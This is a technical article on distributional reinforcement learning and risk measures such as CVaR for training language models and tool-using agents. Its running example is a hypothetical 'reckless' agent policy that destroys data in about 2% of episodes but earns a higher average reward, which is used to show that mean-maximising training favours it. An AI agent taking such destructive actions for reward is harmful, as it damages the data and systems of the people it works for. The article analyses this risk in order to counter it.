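# Return distributions, sampled groups and risk-sensitive objectives in reinforcement learning for language models

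## Background: returns, policy gradients and critics in language-model training

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training procedure adjusts the system's parameters to make high-reward behaviour more likely. Developers apply reinforcement learning to large language models after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They use it for mathematics, code and, increasingly, agents, which are models that call tools such as a database or a search engine over many steps.

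Almost all of this training maximises the average reward, but two systems with similar averages can differ greatly in how often and how badly they fail. Distributional reinforcement learning addresses this by modelling the full probability distribution of the total reward. Language-model training has mostly moved away from predicting total reward. Popular methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization) no longer learn to predict even the average, and instead compare several responses to the same prompt.

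### Text and tool use as a decision problem

The usual formal description is a Markov decision process, in which an agent in each state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Han and Hu (2026) apply this to text in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. The state is the prefix $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$, which consists of the prompt $x$ and all the tokens (words or pieces of words) generated so far. The action is the next token, chosen from 32,000 to 128,000 options according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The transition is deterministic because it only appends the token to the prefix. The token that ends the response earns the score $R(x,y)$ of the whole text, and every other token earns a reward of zero.

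The return is the total reward of one complete response or episode. Other areas of reinforcement learning often discount later rewards, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners set the discount factor to 1 for language models, because the goal is to improve the completion as a whole. The return of a single response is then its final score. That score may come from a reward model, which is a second network that predicts human preferences, or from a checker that compares an answer with a known solution or runs unit tests. Rewards from a checker are called verifiable rewards and are usually 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise.

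One can also treat the entire response as a single action, as many implementations do. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes conventional training this way, as a decision problem with one step. This choice doesn't change the return, but it leaves no intermediate states at which to estimate how well a partial response is going.

Agents need the longer description. Zhang and colleagues model them with a partially observable process, in which the agent observes only part of the world, the next state is uncertain, and rewards may also arrive for partial progress. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, built a small example, a simulated back office with customers, orders and support tickets, where the model has thirteen tools for tasks such as cancelling orders and issuing refunds. At the end, a grader compares the database field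 by field with the one the request should have produced. In this setting, the prefix contains tool outputs as well as the model's own tokens, and an action may be a token or a whole turn, depending on the level of description. The prefix still serves as the state, since it is the only information the policy has, but the underlying world may differ between two identical prefixes. For example, one of Sakib's simulated faults makes a tool return a snapshot from before the latest write, so the record the model sees may not match the one in the database.

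### The policy gradient and the baseline

The model under training is the policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$. For a fixed prompt, the expected return is a sum over all possible responses:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y).$$

Nobody can enumerate that sum, so the gradient has to come from samples. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ makes this possible:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

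The last expression is an average over responses sampled from the policy, so one rollout (a single sampled response or episode) gives an unbiased estimate of it. The estimate is the return multiplied by the gradient of the response's log-probability, which points in the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each token contributes its own term. The REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, uses this estimate.

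The argument also holds for episodes with tools. The probability of such an episode includes the probabilities of the tool outputs, but these do not depend on $\theta$, so their gradient is zero and they drop out. As Sakib puts it, tokens that tools return are not actions, and the sum runs only over the policy's own tokens. Training therefore requires running the tools but not modeling how they behave.

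The estimate is unbiased but noisy, and the standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, a reference value, from the return. On average this changes nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0,$$

because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The step that takes $b$ out of the expectation has a condition attached, which Han and Hu state precisely: given the prompt, the baseline must be independent of the response it is applied to. It may depend on the prompt, and it may depend on the returns of *other* responses to the same prompt. The same argument works token by token, so a baseline may also depend on the prefix before each token.

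A small example shows how much a baseline can help. Suppose a one-parameter logistic policy gives answer A or answer B, each with probability 1/2. The gradient of the log-probability is +1/2 for A and −1/2 for B. If A earns 11 and B earns 10, a single rollout gives a gradient estimate of either 5.5 or −5, while the true gradient is their average, 0.25. Subtracting the expected return, 10.5, from each reward makes both estimates exactly 0.25. The noise never cancels this completely in real models, but subtracting a value close to the expected return helps for the same reason. The return minus the baseline is an estimate of the advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces a rollout or token.

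### What the critic does in PPO

The expected return usually changes along a response. For example, it falls when a proof makes a wrong step. A critic is a learned model $V_\phi(s)$ that predicts the expected return from each prefix $s$. Its best-known use in language-model training is in proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in much of the early work on learning from human feedback.

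A PPO step begins with rollouts from the current policy. The critic assigns a value to every prefix in them, and the trainer computes how much each token changed the predicted return, $\delta_t = r_t + V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$. The advantage of a token is a weighted sum of this change and the later ones, $\hat A_t = \sum_i \lambda^i \delta_{t+i}$, where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the critic's later predictions. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate values cancel and the advantage is the return minus the critic's prediction, $R - V_\phi(s_t)$. The textbook illustrates this with a response that scores 0.73, where the critic's predictions rise from 0.45 to 0.73 over the response. Early tokens get an advantage of up to 0.28, and the last token gets zero because the prediction had already reached 0.73.

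The policy update multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio further once it rises above a narrow band around 1 for a positive advantage, or falls below the band for a negative one. Without clipping, several steps on the same batch could move the policy too far from the one that produced the data. The critic update reduces the squared error between the critic's predictions and the returns, or an estimate of the returns when $\lambda$ is below 1.

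Critics require a lot of memory and computation. Zhang and colleagues note that the critic is typically as large as the policy, and training from human feedback also uses a reward model and a frozen reference copy. It is also unclear how much critics learn. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, froze a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, trained a PPO critic on its rollouts, and compared the critic's predictions at about 5,000 intermediate prefixes of mathematics problems with the average result of 20 fresh continuations from each. Using the average reward of 40 responses to the prompt as the prediction for every prefix gave a mean absolute error of 0.164. The critic's error was 0.161 on problems it had not trained on and 0.152 on problems it had (both at $\lambda = 1$). That is a poor result for a second large network, but the reference averages are themselves imprecise. With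 20 continuations, a success rate near one half has a standard error of about 0.11, so noise in the reference may account for a good part of all three errors and hide some of the difference between them.

Even a perfect critic of this kind would give only one number per prefix, the mean return, because the mean minimises squared error. It would therefore give the same value to a prefix from which the return is always 0.5 and a prefix from which it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The mean is sufficient for maximising the average return, but not for anything that depends on the spread of returns.

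### Where the randomness in a return comes from

The most familiar source of variation in returns is the policy's own sampling. Models normally draw each token at random from their predicted probabilities, and those draws can change which tool an agent calls next. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) attributes many agent failures to this randomness, with the same model completing a task on one run and failing it on another.

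The environment adds its own randomness through tools that time out, users who answer differently and networks that drop requests. Sakib measured how much. Writing $\omega$ for everything random in the environment, the variance of the return at a fixed prompt splits into two parts,

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}_\omega\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid \omega]\big) + \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid \omega)\big],$$

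of which the first is the environment's. Sakib ran a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 tasks, each under eight different fault schedules with eight rollouts per schedule, at a fault rate of 0.25 per eligible tool call. The environment's share was 0.33 to 0.38 at the start of training and 0.44 to 0.53 after 100 steps. Plausibly it rose because the policy itself became more consistent. The faults in this simulator were deliberately set high enough for luck to matter, so the figures show that the share can be large and not that it is typical. Nor is the second part purely the policy's doing, since it includes cases where one rollout recovers from a fault and another does not.

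Graders also make mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a noisy checker by two rates, the chance that a wrong solution passes and the chance that a correct one fails. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers, while language-model judges tend to accept wrong ones. Some of these errors are systematic. A brittle matching rule that rejects "0.50" when the reference answer is "1/2" will do so every time, which distorts the reward but adds no spread for a given response. A judge model that samples its verdict does add spread, and the textbook notes that its sampling temperature is commonly set to 0 for that reason. When Sakib made the grader report one in ten true successes as a failure, rewards differed within 2,080 of 3,726 sets (56%) of eight correct rollouts.

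The source of the spread matters because tool failures will still occur after deployment, so they belong in the return distribution that a cautious developer cares about, whereas a grader's randomness exists only in training. Tool failures do make learning harder. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), agents trained with occasional random tool errors did about as well as others in a failure-free test, but clearly worse once the error rate in training reached 10%. On the other hand, Sakib's agents trained with independent faults succeeded on 61.8% of test episodes with faults, against 56.4% for agents trained without any. The comparison was not controlled, but it fits the idea that a policy can learn to cope with failures it has met.

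The choice of prompt is the remaining source of randomness in the return, and it is easy to confuse with risk. If a policy always solves one problem and never solves another, the returns pooled over both look random, even though the outcome on each problem is certain. A return distribution is always defined for a given starting point, so the prompt stays fixed.

Single-turn tasks with a deterministic checker are the simplest case. Each transition only appends a token and the score is a fixed function of the text, so for a given prompt all the randomness in the return comes from sampling the policy. Much of the published work on mathematics and code is in or near this case, but work on agents with live tools is not.

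### A careful and a reckless policy

Take one agent task and two policies for it. The careful policy always returns 0.70. The reckless policy returns 1 with probability 0.98 and −10 with probability 0.02, because now and then it destroys data. Its mean is

$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times (-10) = 0.78.$$

Maximizing the mean return leads to the reckless policy. Suppose the model acts recklessly with probability $q$ and carefully otherwise. Its expected return is $0.70 + 0.08q$, which increases with $q$, so following the expected policy gradient always makes the model more reckless. A perfect critic does not change this. At $q = 1/2$ it predicts 0.74 for the prompt, which gives the reckless choice an advantage of +0.04 and the careful one −0.04. Even with exact gradients, training therefore leads to an agent that destroys data in one episode out of fifty.

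The designer could set a larger penalty for lost data, but choosing it requires knowing how often the loss happens. At a 2% failure rate, the careful policy has the higher mean once the reward for losing data is below −14. At 1% the threshold is −29, and at 0.1% it is −299. The failure rate is usually unknown before training, and it changes as the policy changes. Setting an enormous penalty to be safe makes the gradient noisier. And −10 may already reflect how bad an incident is, in which case the operator objects to running a 2% chance of it for a slightly better average.

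That objection concerns the shape of the distribution. Addressing it requires an objective that gives extra weight to the low end, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction of outcomes. Such an objective can't be computed from the two means alone. What information about the return distribution does a learner need to prefer the careful policy, and can a handful of rollouts provide it?

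## How distributional reinforcement learning models the spread of returns

A distributional critic predicts the whole return distribution from each state, so a learner can use it to prefer the careful policy. Researchers had studied the distribution of returns since the 1970s, mostly for special purposes such as risk-sensitive control. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) proposed learning the distribution as a general way to train agents, and the two main ways of representing it date from that year.

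### The distributional Bellman equation

An ordinary critic relies on the Bellman equation, which links the expected return at one step to the expected return at the next. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the expected return after action $a$ in state $s$. Then

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R(s,a)] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[Q(S',A')],$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $S'$ and $A'$ are the random next state and action, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The equation lets a critic learn from a single step. Its training target is the reward it just observed plus its own prediction for the next state, a procedure known as bootstrapping.

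The distributional version drops the expectations:

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma\, Z(S',A').$$

Here $Z(s,a)$ is the random return. The $D$ above the equals sign means equality in distribution, so both sides take each value with the same probability. They need not be equal on a given draw, just as two fair dice have the same distribution but usually show different numbers. Taking the mean of both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation.

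The right-hand side mixes the return distributions of the possible next states in proportion to their probabilities, multiplies the returns by $\gamma$ and adds the reward. For a language model with a discount factor of 1 and a single score at the end, it only mixes distributions until the last token. In the example of the careful and the reckless policy, a model that acts recklessly half the time has a return of 0.70 with probability 0.50, 1 with probability 0.49 and −10 with probability 0.01. An ordinary critic estimates only the mean of this distribution, which is 0.74.

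### Why evaluation converges and control may not

Bellemare and colleagues proved that repeated updates of this kind converge to the true return distribution when the policy stays fixed. They measured error with the Wasserstein metric, which in its simplest form is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For example, the distance between a guaranteed return of 3 and a guaranteed return of 5 is 2. Adding the same reward to both distributions doesn't change the distance, discounting multiplies it by $\gamma$, and mixing over next states can't make it larger than the largest distance among those states. Each update therefore multiplies the largest error over all states by at most $\gamma$, so the update is a contraction.

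Whether an update shrinks the distance between return distributions depends on the metric. Total variation, for example, ignores how far apart outcomes are, so returns of 3 and 5 are at the maximum distance and stay there after discounting to 2.7 and 4.5. At $\gamma = 1$, the usual choice for language models, the contraction argument does not show that distances shrink either. But if every episode ends within $T$ steps, $T$ rounds of exact updates still give the correct return distribution, because correct information spreads backwards from the final reward one step per round.

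The guarantee fails for control, where the agent also changes its policy by choosing the action with the highest predicted mean. Bellemare and colleagues showed this with a two-state example. The first state leads to the second, where the agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a gamble with a reward of 1.01 or −0.99, each equally likely. The gamble has the higher mean, 0.01. Suppose the critic's only error is that it predicts both of the gamble's rewards 0.02 too low. The gamble's predicted mean is then −0.01, so the agent switches to the safe action, and the next update assigns the first state a guaranteed return of 0. The correct distribution there is the gamble's, which is a Wasserstein distance of 1 away. One update has turned an error of 0.02 into an error of 1, although the mean at the first state is off by only 0.01.

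If the two actions have exactly the same mean, some tie-breaking rules can make the predicted distribution alternate forever even though the means converge. PPO's critic is closer to the safe case because it evaluates the current policy instead of a greedy one. But that policy still changes during training, and the distribution can change much more than the mean. For example, going from the careful policy to the reckless one raises the mean by 0.08 and lowers the worst outcome by 10.7.

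### C51: fixed returns, learned probabilities

A computer can't store an arbitrary distribution, so every practical method approximates it. The C51 algorithm of Bellemare and colleagues assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced returns, called atoms. The network outputs one number per atom, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The algorithm is named after the 51 atoms between −10 and 10 used for Atari video games.

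An update takes the predicted distribution at the next state and moves each atom $z_j$ to $r + \gamma z_j$. The moved atoms usually land between the fixed ones, so a projection splits the probability of each between its two neighbours, with more going to the nearer one. Probability that lands outside the range goes to the nearest end atom. The result is a target probability $m_i$ for each original atom, and training minimises the cross-entropy $-\sum_i m_i \log p_i$ between these targets and the network's prediction $p_i$ for the current state. C51 therefore treats predicting the return as classification over the atoms, using the same loss that language models use to learn to predict the next token.

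A small example uses 13 atoms at the integers from −11 to 1 and a discount factor of 1. The agent receives a reward of −0.2 for making a tool call, and at the next prefix the critic predicts the returns of the reckless policy.

| Predicted next return | Probability | After adding the reward of −0.2 | Probability sent to the atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.784 to 1 and 0.196 to 0 |
| −10 | 0.02 | −10.2 | 0.016 to −10 and 0.004 to −11 |

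The target has the correct mean, 0.78 − 0.2 = 0.58. Suppose the critic is untrained at the current prefix and gives each atom a probability of 1/13, or 0.077. The derivative of the loss with respect to output $i$ is $p_i - m_i$, so a gradient step of size 1 on the outputs raises the probability of a return of 1 from 0.077 to 0.152. The step lowers the output for the atom at −10 by less than it lowers the outputs for atoms with a target of zero, because the target at −10 is 0.016.

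The projection preserves the mean as long as no return falls outside the range, but it adds spread. In the table, an outcome of exactly 0.8 became a mixture of 0 and 1. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) found in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that this added spread made a categorical method overestimate the variance along a chain of states. Using more atoms reduces the added spread. A badly chosen range is a worse problem for anyone interested in the tail. If the lowest atom is at −5, the critic records a loss of 10 as a loss of 5.

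The convergence proof for C51 used the Wasserstein metric, but the algorithm minimised cross-entropy. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) narrowed this gap between theory and practice. It connected the projection to the Cramér distance, which is based on squared differences between cumulative probabilities, and proved that categorical learning from samples converges.

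### QR-DQN: fixed probabilities, learned returns

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) reversed the design. Its QR-DQN algorithm gives each of $N$ returns a fixed probability of $1/N$ and learns their values. The $i$-th value $\theta_i$ estimates the quantile at level $\tau_i = (2i-1)/(2N)$, the value that the return falls below with probability $\tau_i$. With four quantiles, the levels are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. QR-DQN needs no preset range of returns and no projection onto atoms.

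The learner finds each quantile by minimising an asymmetric loss. For a target return $z$ and an estimate $\theta$, let $u = z - \theta$. The loss is

$$\rho_\tau(u) = u\,\big(\tau - \mathbf{1}[u < 0]\big),$$

so an error costs $\tau$ per unit when the target lies above the estimate and $1-\tau$ per unit when it lies below. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ raises the estimate by $\eta\tau$ if the target is higher and lowers it by $\eta(1-\tau)$ if the target is lower. The two movements balance when a fraction $\tau$ of targets falls below the estimate, which is the definition of the quantile. The gradient from a single sample is also unbiased. Dabney and colleagues needed this property because minimising the Wasserstein distance to a handful of samples generally leads to the wrong distribution.

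The table shows one update with $\eta = 0.1$ for two possible targets, again after a tool call that costs 0.2.

| Level | Current estimate | After a target of 0.8 | After a target of −10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.2125 | 0.1125 |
| 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.5375 | 0.4375 |
| 0.625 | 0.70 | 0.7625 | 0.6625 |
| 0.875 | 0.90 | 0.8875 | 0.8875 |

A target of 0.1 would have produced the same last column as −10.2, because the step depends only on which side of the estimate the target falls. (Dabney and colleagues also tested a smoothed loss, for which the step shrinks when the error is small.) One extreme return therefore can't move the estimates far, but the estimates can also omit a rare catastrophe. If this critic learns from the reckless policy's final returns, all four estimates settle near 1, because even the lowest level, 0.125, is above the 2% failure rate. The critic's mean is then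 about 1 instead of 0.78. With the 200 quantiles that QR-DQN used on Atari, four estimates, exactly 2% of the total, settle at −10. The estimates would still omit data loss that occurred in one episode out of a thousand, because the lowest of 200 levels is 0.0025.

Rowland and colleagues built a small decision problem in which this kind of error changes the agent's choice. One action had rewards with a long upper tail, and the other had a lower mean and a long lower tail. The quantile method missed part of both tails, so it preferred the worse action. A categorical method with atoms at 0, 1 and 2 also preferred the worse action, because many returns lay outside its range.

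### What bootstrapping can learn exactly

A critic with a finite number of outputs stores only a few statistics of the return distribution. Rowland and colleagues asked which sets of statistics can be computed at one state from their values at the next, with no other information about the next state's return distribution. They call such a set Bellman closed. The mean is closed by itself, because the ordinary Bellman equation gives it in terms of the mean at the next state. The mean and the second moment are closed together, because the average of $(R + \gamma Z')^2$ depends on the next return $Z'$ only through its first two moments.

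The median isn't closed. Suppose an agent moves to prefix A or prefix B with equal probability, and all returns are 0 or 1. If A gives 0 with probability 0.6 and B always gives 1, the combined return is 1 with probability 0.7, so its median is 1. If A always gives 0 and B gives 1 with probability 0.6, the combined return is 0 with probability 0.7, so its median is 0. The median is 0 at A and 1 at B in both cases, so those two medians don't determine the combined median.

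Rowland and colleagues proved that moments are essentially the only finite closed sets among statistics that are averages of a function of the return. The statistics behind C51 and QR-DQN are not closed, so bootstrapping gives slightly wrong values even with a separate table entry for every state. Rowland and colleagues also proved that the average error shrinks as the number of atoms or quantiles grows, but the bounds are loose. For 51 atoms and a discount factor of 0.99, the categorical bound is 0.99 on quantities between 0 and 1. The better reason to trust these methods is that the learned distributions are often accurate in tests.

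Some designs, however, learn the wrong distribution. Rowland and colleagues tried learning expectiles, which generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median, by changing only the loss in the quantile method. Along a chain of states, the predicted distribution collapsed to a single point because the update treated learned statistics as if they were sampled returns. They fixed this by constructing a distribution with the learned expectiles before each update. Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Bridge Critics*, report a related problem in critics that use diffusion models, which generate samples by gradually removing noise. Each round of bootstrapping adds an approximation error, and the accumulated errors push the prediction towards a bell curve whatever the true shape. To avoid this, they learn the quantile function instead of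 generating returns directly.

Language-model training with one final score is easier than the case in the theorem. Without intermediate rewards or discounting, the return distribution at a prefix is a mixture of the return distributions at the next prefixes. The average of any function of the return, such as the probability that it falls below a threshold, is then the same mixture of the averages at the next prefixes. A categorical critic with an atom at every possible score needs no projection. Quantiles remain inexact in this case, since the median example was also a plain mixture.

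The restriction applies again to most statistics when individual turns have their own rewards or penalties. The average of $\exp(\beta Z)$ still stays exact without discounting, because $\exp(\beta(R+Z'))$ is the product of $\exp(\beta R)$ and $\exp(\beta Z')$. One of the risk measures in the next section uses this average. A trainer can also avoid the restriction by fitting the critic to the final returns of complete rollouts, as PPO can at $\lambda = 1$, but this makes the targets noisier.

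### Spread of returns and uncertainty about them

Both Bellemare and colleagues and Dabney and colleagues stress that the return distribution describes randomness in the agent's interaction with its environment, not the learner's uncertainty about its estimate. More data reduces that uncertainty but not the spread of the returns themselves. After a million tosses of a fair coin, a good critic still predicts heads or tails with equal probability, although little uncertainty about that prediction remains.

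The predicted return distribution can also be narrow when the learner's uncertainty is large, which is dangerous because the policy looks safe. Suppose a critic trains on 20 rollouts of the reckless policy and none of them loses data, which has probability $0.98^{20}$, or about two in three. A critic that fits those returns will predict 1 with near certainty, but 20 rollouts are far too few to rule out a 2% failure rate. A learner needs something else to represent this uncertainty, such as several critics trained on different samples of the data, whose disagreement gives a rough measure of it.

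The spread depends on what the state includes. In the Atari game Pong, the timing of the reward depends on internal registers that the agent can't see, so C51 predicted two peaks, one for a reward still to come and one for a reward already received. Someone who could read the registers would have predicted a single peak. A prefix can lack information in the same way when a tool returns an outdated record.

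### Why agents that maximise the mean also improved

C51 and QR-DQN still choose the action with the highest mean, so even with perfect return distributions they would pick the reckless policy. Surprisingly, they still played much better than DQN, an earlier agent with a similar network that predicts only the mean return of each action. Across 57 Atari games, with scores as a percentage of a human baseline, DQN's median was 79%, C51's was 178% and QR-DQN's was 211%. The means were 228%, 701% and 915%, but outliers dominate them. Bellemare and colleagues originally reported a mean of 1,010% for C51, and correcting the episode length in a single game, Atlantis, lowered it to 701%. All of these figures use the best scores during training, so they overstate how well every method performs.

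In a range of simple settings, learning the distribution of returns does not give a less noisy estimate of the mean. Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an ordinary learner and a categorical learner given the same experience hold exactly the same means at every step, provided they use a table of states and the usual updates. The same is true of some linear models. When the means are identical, their variance and the actions the agent picks are also identical.

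The experiments are consistent with the proofs. On two small control tasks with linear models, the ordinary learner was faster than the distributional ones, whose performance also dropped more when the models had few input features. With a two-layer neural network in place of the fixed features, C51 generally did better than DQN. So the benefit seems to come from how the distributional objective trains a deep network, and there are two main explanations for why this helps.

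One possible reason that learning the return distribution helps is that it provides a richer training signal. A network that predicts 51 probabilities must distinguish situations that have the same mean return but different possible outcomes, and the features it learns may also help it predict the mean. Bellemare and colleagues describe these extra predictions as auxiliary tasks. These tasks have an advantage over arbitrary ones because they concern the agent's own return.

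The other explanation is the classification loss. If the critic predicts 0.78 and the return is −10, the derivative of the squared error is about 21.6 in size, whereas the derivative for each output of a categorical critic is never larger than 1. This makes training a categorical critic less sensitive to the scale of rewards. Lyle and colleagues found that a variant of C51 without the softmax and cross-entropy did worse with neural networks, and they cite a result from ordinary regression in which a distributional loss improved accuracy even with fixed features. However, *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) concludes that a better-behaved loss can't be the sole reason for C51's performance. QR-DQN's results support this conclusion, since it beat C51 without a classification loss. Both explanations probably hold to some degree, but nobody has cleanly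 separated their effects.

The advantage also depends on the task. In *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small corrections to frozen robot policies. They judged distributional objectives unnecessary because the corrections mainly shifted the mean of the predicted values, and normalising the critic's internal activations was enough to make it sensitive to the corrections. Ding and colleagues, by contrast, report better results on simulated robots from a more expressive distributional critic, though they compared it mainly with other distributional critics.

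### How much data quantile methods need

*Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Peng and Zhang, 2026) gives the most detailed recent analysis of whether learning 200 numbers per state instead of one requires more data. It considers a fixed policy in a discounted problem with finitely many states and actions, and assumes $n$ sampled transitions from every state-action pair. The estimator builds an empirical model of the environment from these samples and computes the $m$ quantiles that bootstrapping would reach in that model.

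With $m$ quantiles and $n$ samples, the largest error in any quantile grows at most like $\sqrt{m/n}$, apart from logarithmic factors. By this bound, going from 50 to 200 quantiles takes four times as much data for the same accuracy. This error is measured against the result of quantile bootstrapping with unlimited data, which itself differs from the true return distribution. That difference shrinks as $m$ grows, at a rate that depends on how smooth the distribution is.

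The results are more favourable for smooth averages over the whole distribution. Cheng and colleagues proved that, for large $n$, the variance of their estimate reaches the semiparametric efficiency bound, the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve without assuming a particular shape for the distribution. This remains true in the limit of infinitely many quantiles, so using quantiles to describe the distribution loses no efficiency asymptotically. The guarantee for confidence intervals is much weaker, because their bound on the error of the normal approximation scales as $m^{13/4} n^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, with $m = 10$ quantiles this falls below 1 only when $n$ exceeds $10^{13}$. The approximation may well be good at much smaller $n$, but the bound doesn't guarantee this.

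Cheng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which quantile learning estimated the *mean* better than ordinary bootstrapping. This is consistent with the equivalence results of Lyle and colleagues, which cover categorical methods but not quantile regression. Quantile learning probably did better because its steps are bounded, as in the worked example. Bounded steps make the estimate less noisy when rewards are occasionally extreme, but they also bias it. That bias is worth accepting if the extreme rewards are noise, but dangerous if they reflect the data loss that the operator is worried about.

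None of this theory transfers directly to language models, because nobody can sample every prefix, deep networks share parameters across prefixes, and returns that are scores of 0 or 1 are far from smoothly distributed.

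## Risk measures and what each needs to know about the distribution

To decide which of two policies is better, a trainer needs a rule that turns each policy's return distribution into one number. A risk measure is such a rule, and the mean is the simplest one. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for using a different measure, which is that very safe responses can offset harmful ones if training constrains only the average harm.

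Most risk measures come from finance, where authors often count losses as positive numbers. Here, higher values are better, so a low value means high risk. All the measures below equal $c$ when the return is certain to be $c$. The careful policy always returns 0.70, so its value is 0.70 under every measure, and only the reckless policy's value changes with the measure.

### Variance penalties

The oldest approach subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, $\mathbb{E}[Z] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)$, where $Z$ is the return. The reckless policy has a variance of $0.98 \times 0.02 \times 11^2 \approx 2.37$, so the careful policy scores higher for any $\lambda$ above about 0.034. This objective requires only the first two moments of the return, which a critic can learn exactly by bootstrapping.

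The mean and variance don't show whether the rare outcomes are good or bad. A policy that returns 0.56 with probability 0.98 and 11.56 with probability 0.02 has the same mean and variance as the reckless policy, but its rare outcome is a large gain instead of lost data. A variance penalty can even rank a policy below another that it never does worse than. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a policy that returns 0.70 with probability 0.98 and 11.70 otherwise has a value of 0.68, which is less than the careful policy's 0.70.

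### Value at risk and CVaR

The quantile at level $u$, written $F^{-1}(u)$, is the lowest return $z$ for which the probability of getting $z$ or less is at least $u$. Value at risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the quantile $F^{-1}(\alpha)$. For the reckless policy, the quantile is −10 up to level 0.02 and 1 above it. Its VaR at 0.05 is therefore 1, which is better than the careful policy's 0.70. It would still be 1 if losing data gave a return of −1,000 instead of −10, because VaR does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond the threshold are.

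CVaR averages all the quantiles up to the threshold:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

For the reckless policy at $\alpha = 0.05$, the worst 5% of outcomes consists of the 2% that lose data and another 3% that return 1, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05} = \frac{0.02 \times (-10) + 0.03 \times 1}{0.05} = -3.4.$$

CVaR requires the whole tail below level $\alpha$. A well-trained critic with 200 quantiles could estimate that tail here, since its ten lowest estimates would average −3.4. The choice of $\alpha$ matters little in this example. For $\alpha \geq 0.02$, the reckless policy's CVaR is $1 - 0.22/\alpha$, so the careful policy has the higher CVaR at every level below about 0.73.

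Many papers define CVaR as the mean of all returns at or below the VaR, including Liu and colleagues' paper and *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025). This conditional mean equals the tail average for continuous distributions but can differ greatly from it when many outcomes have the same return. The VaR of the reckless policy at 0.05 is 1, and every return is at or below 1, so the conditional mean is the ordinary mean, 0.78. In *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, Acerbi (2001) called the tail average "expected shortfall" and reserved "CVaR" for the conditional mean, but later authors mostly use the two names interchangeably. The distinction matters for language models because checkers often give only a few different scores.

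CVaR is awkward to optimise because it isn't an average over individual outcomes. As Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, point out, changing one large loss can move both the threshold and the set of outcomes beyond it. The standard remedy comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, who found a formula that yields VaR and CVaR together. For returns it reads

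$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_\eta \Big\{ \eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - Z)_+\big] \Big\},$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. Raising the trial threshold $\eta$ slightly gains that amount but costs $P(Z<\eta)/\alpha$ times as much, so it pays until a fraction $\alpha$ of the returns lies below $\eta$. The best threshold is the VaR, and the maximum is the CVaR. For the reckless policy at $\alpha = 0.05$, the expression is −4 at $\eta = 0$, −3.4 at $\eta = 1$ and −5.3 at $\eta = 1.1$.

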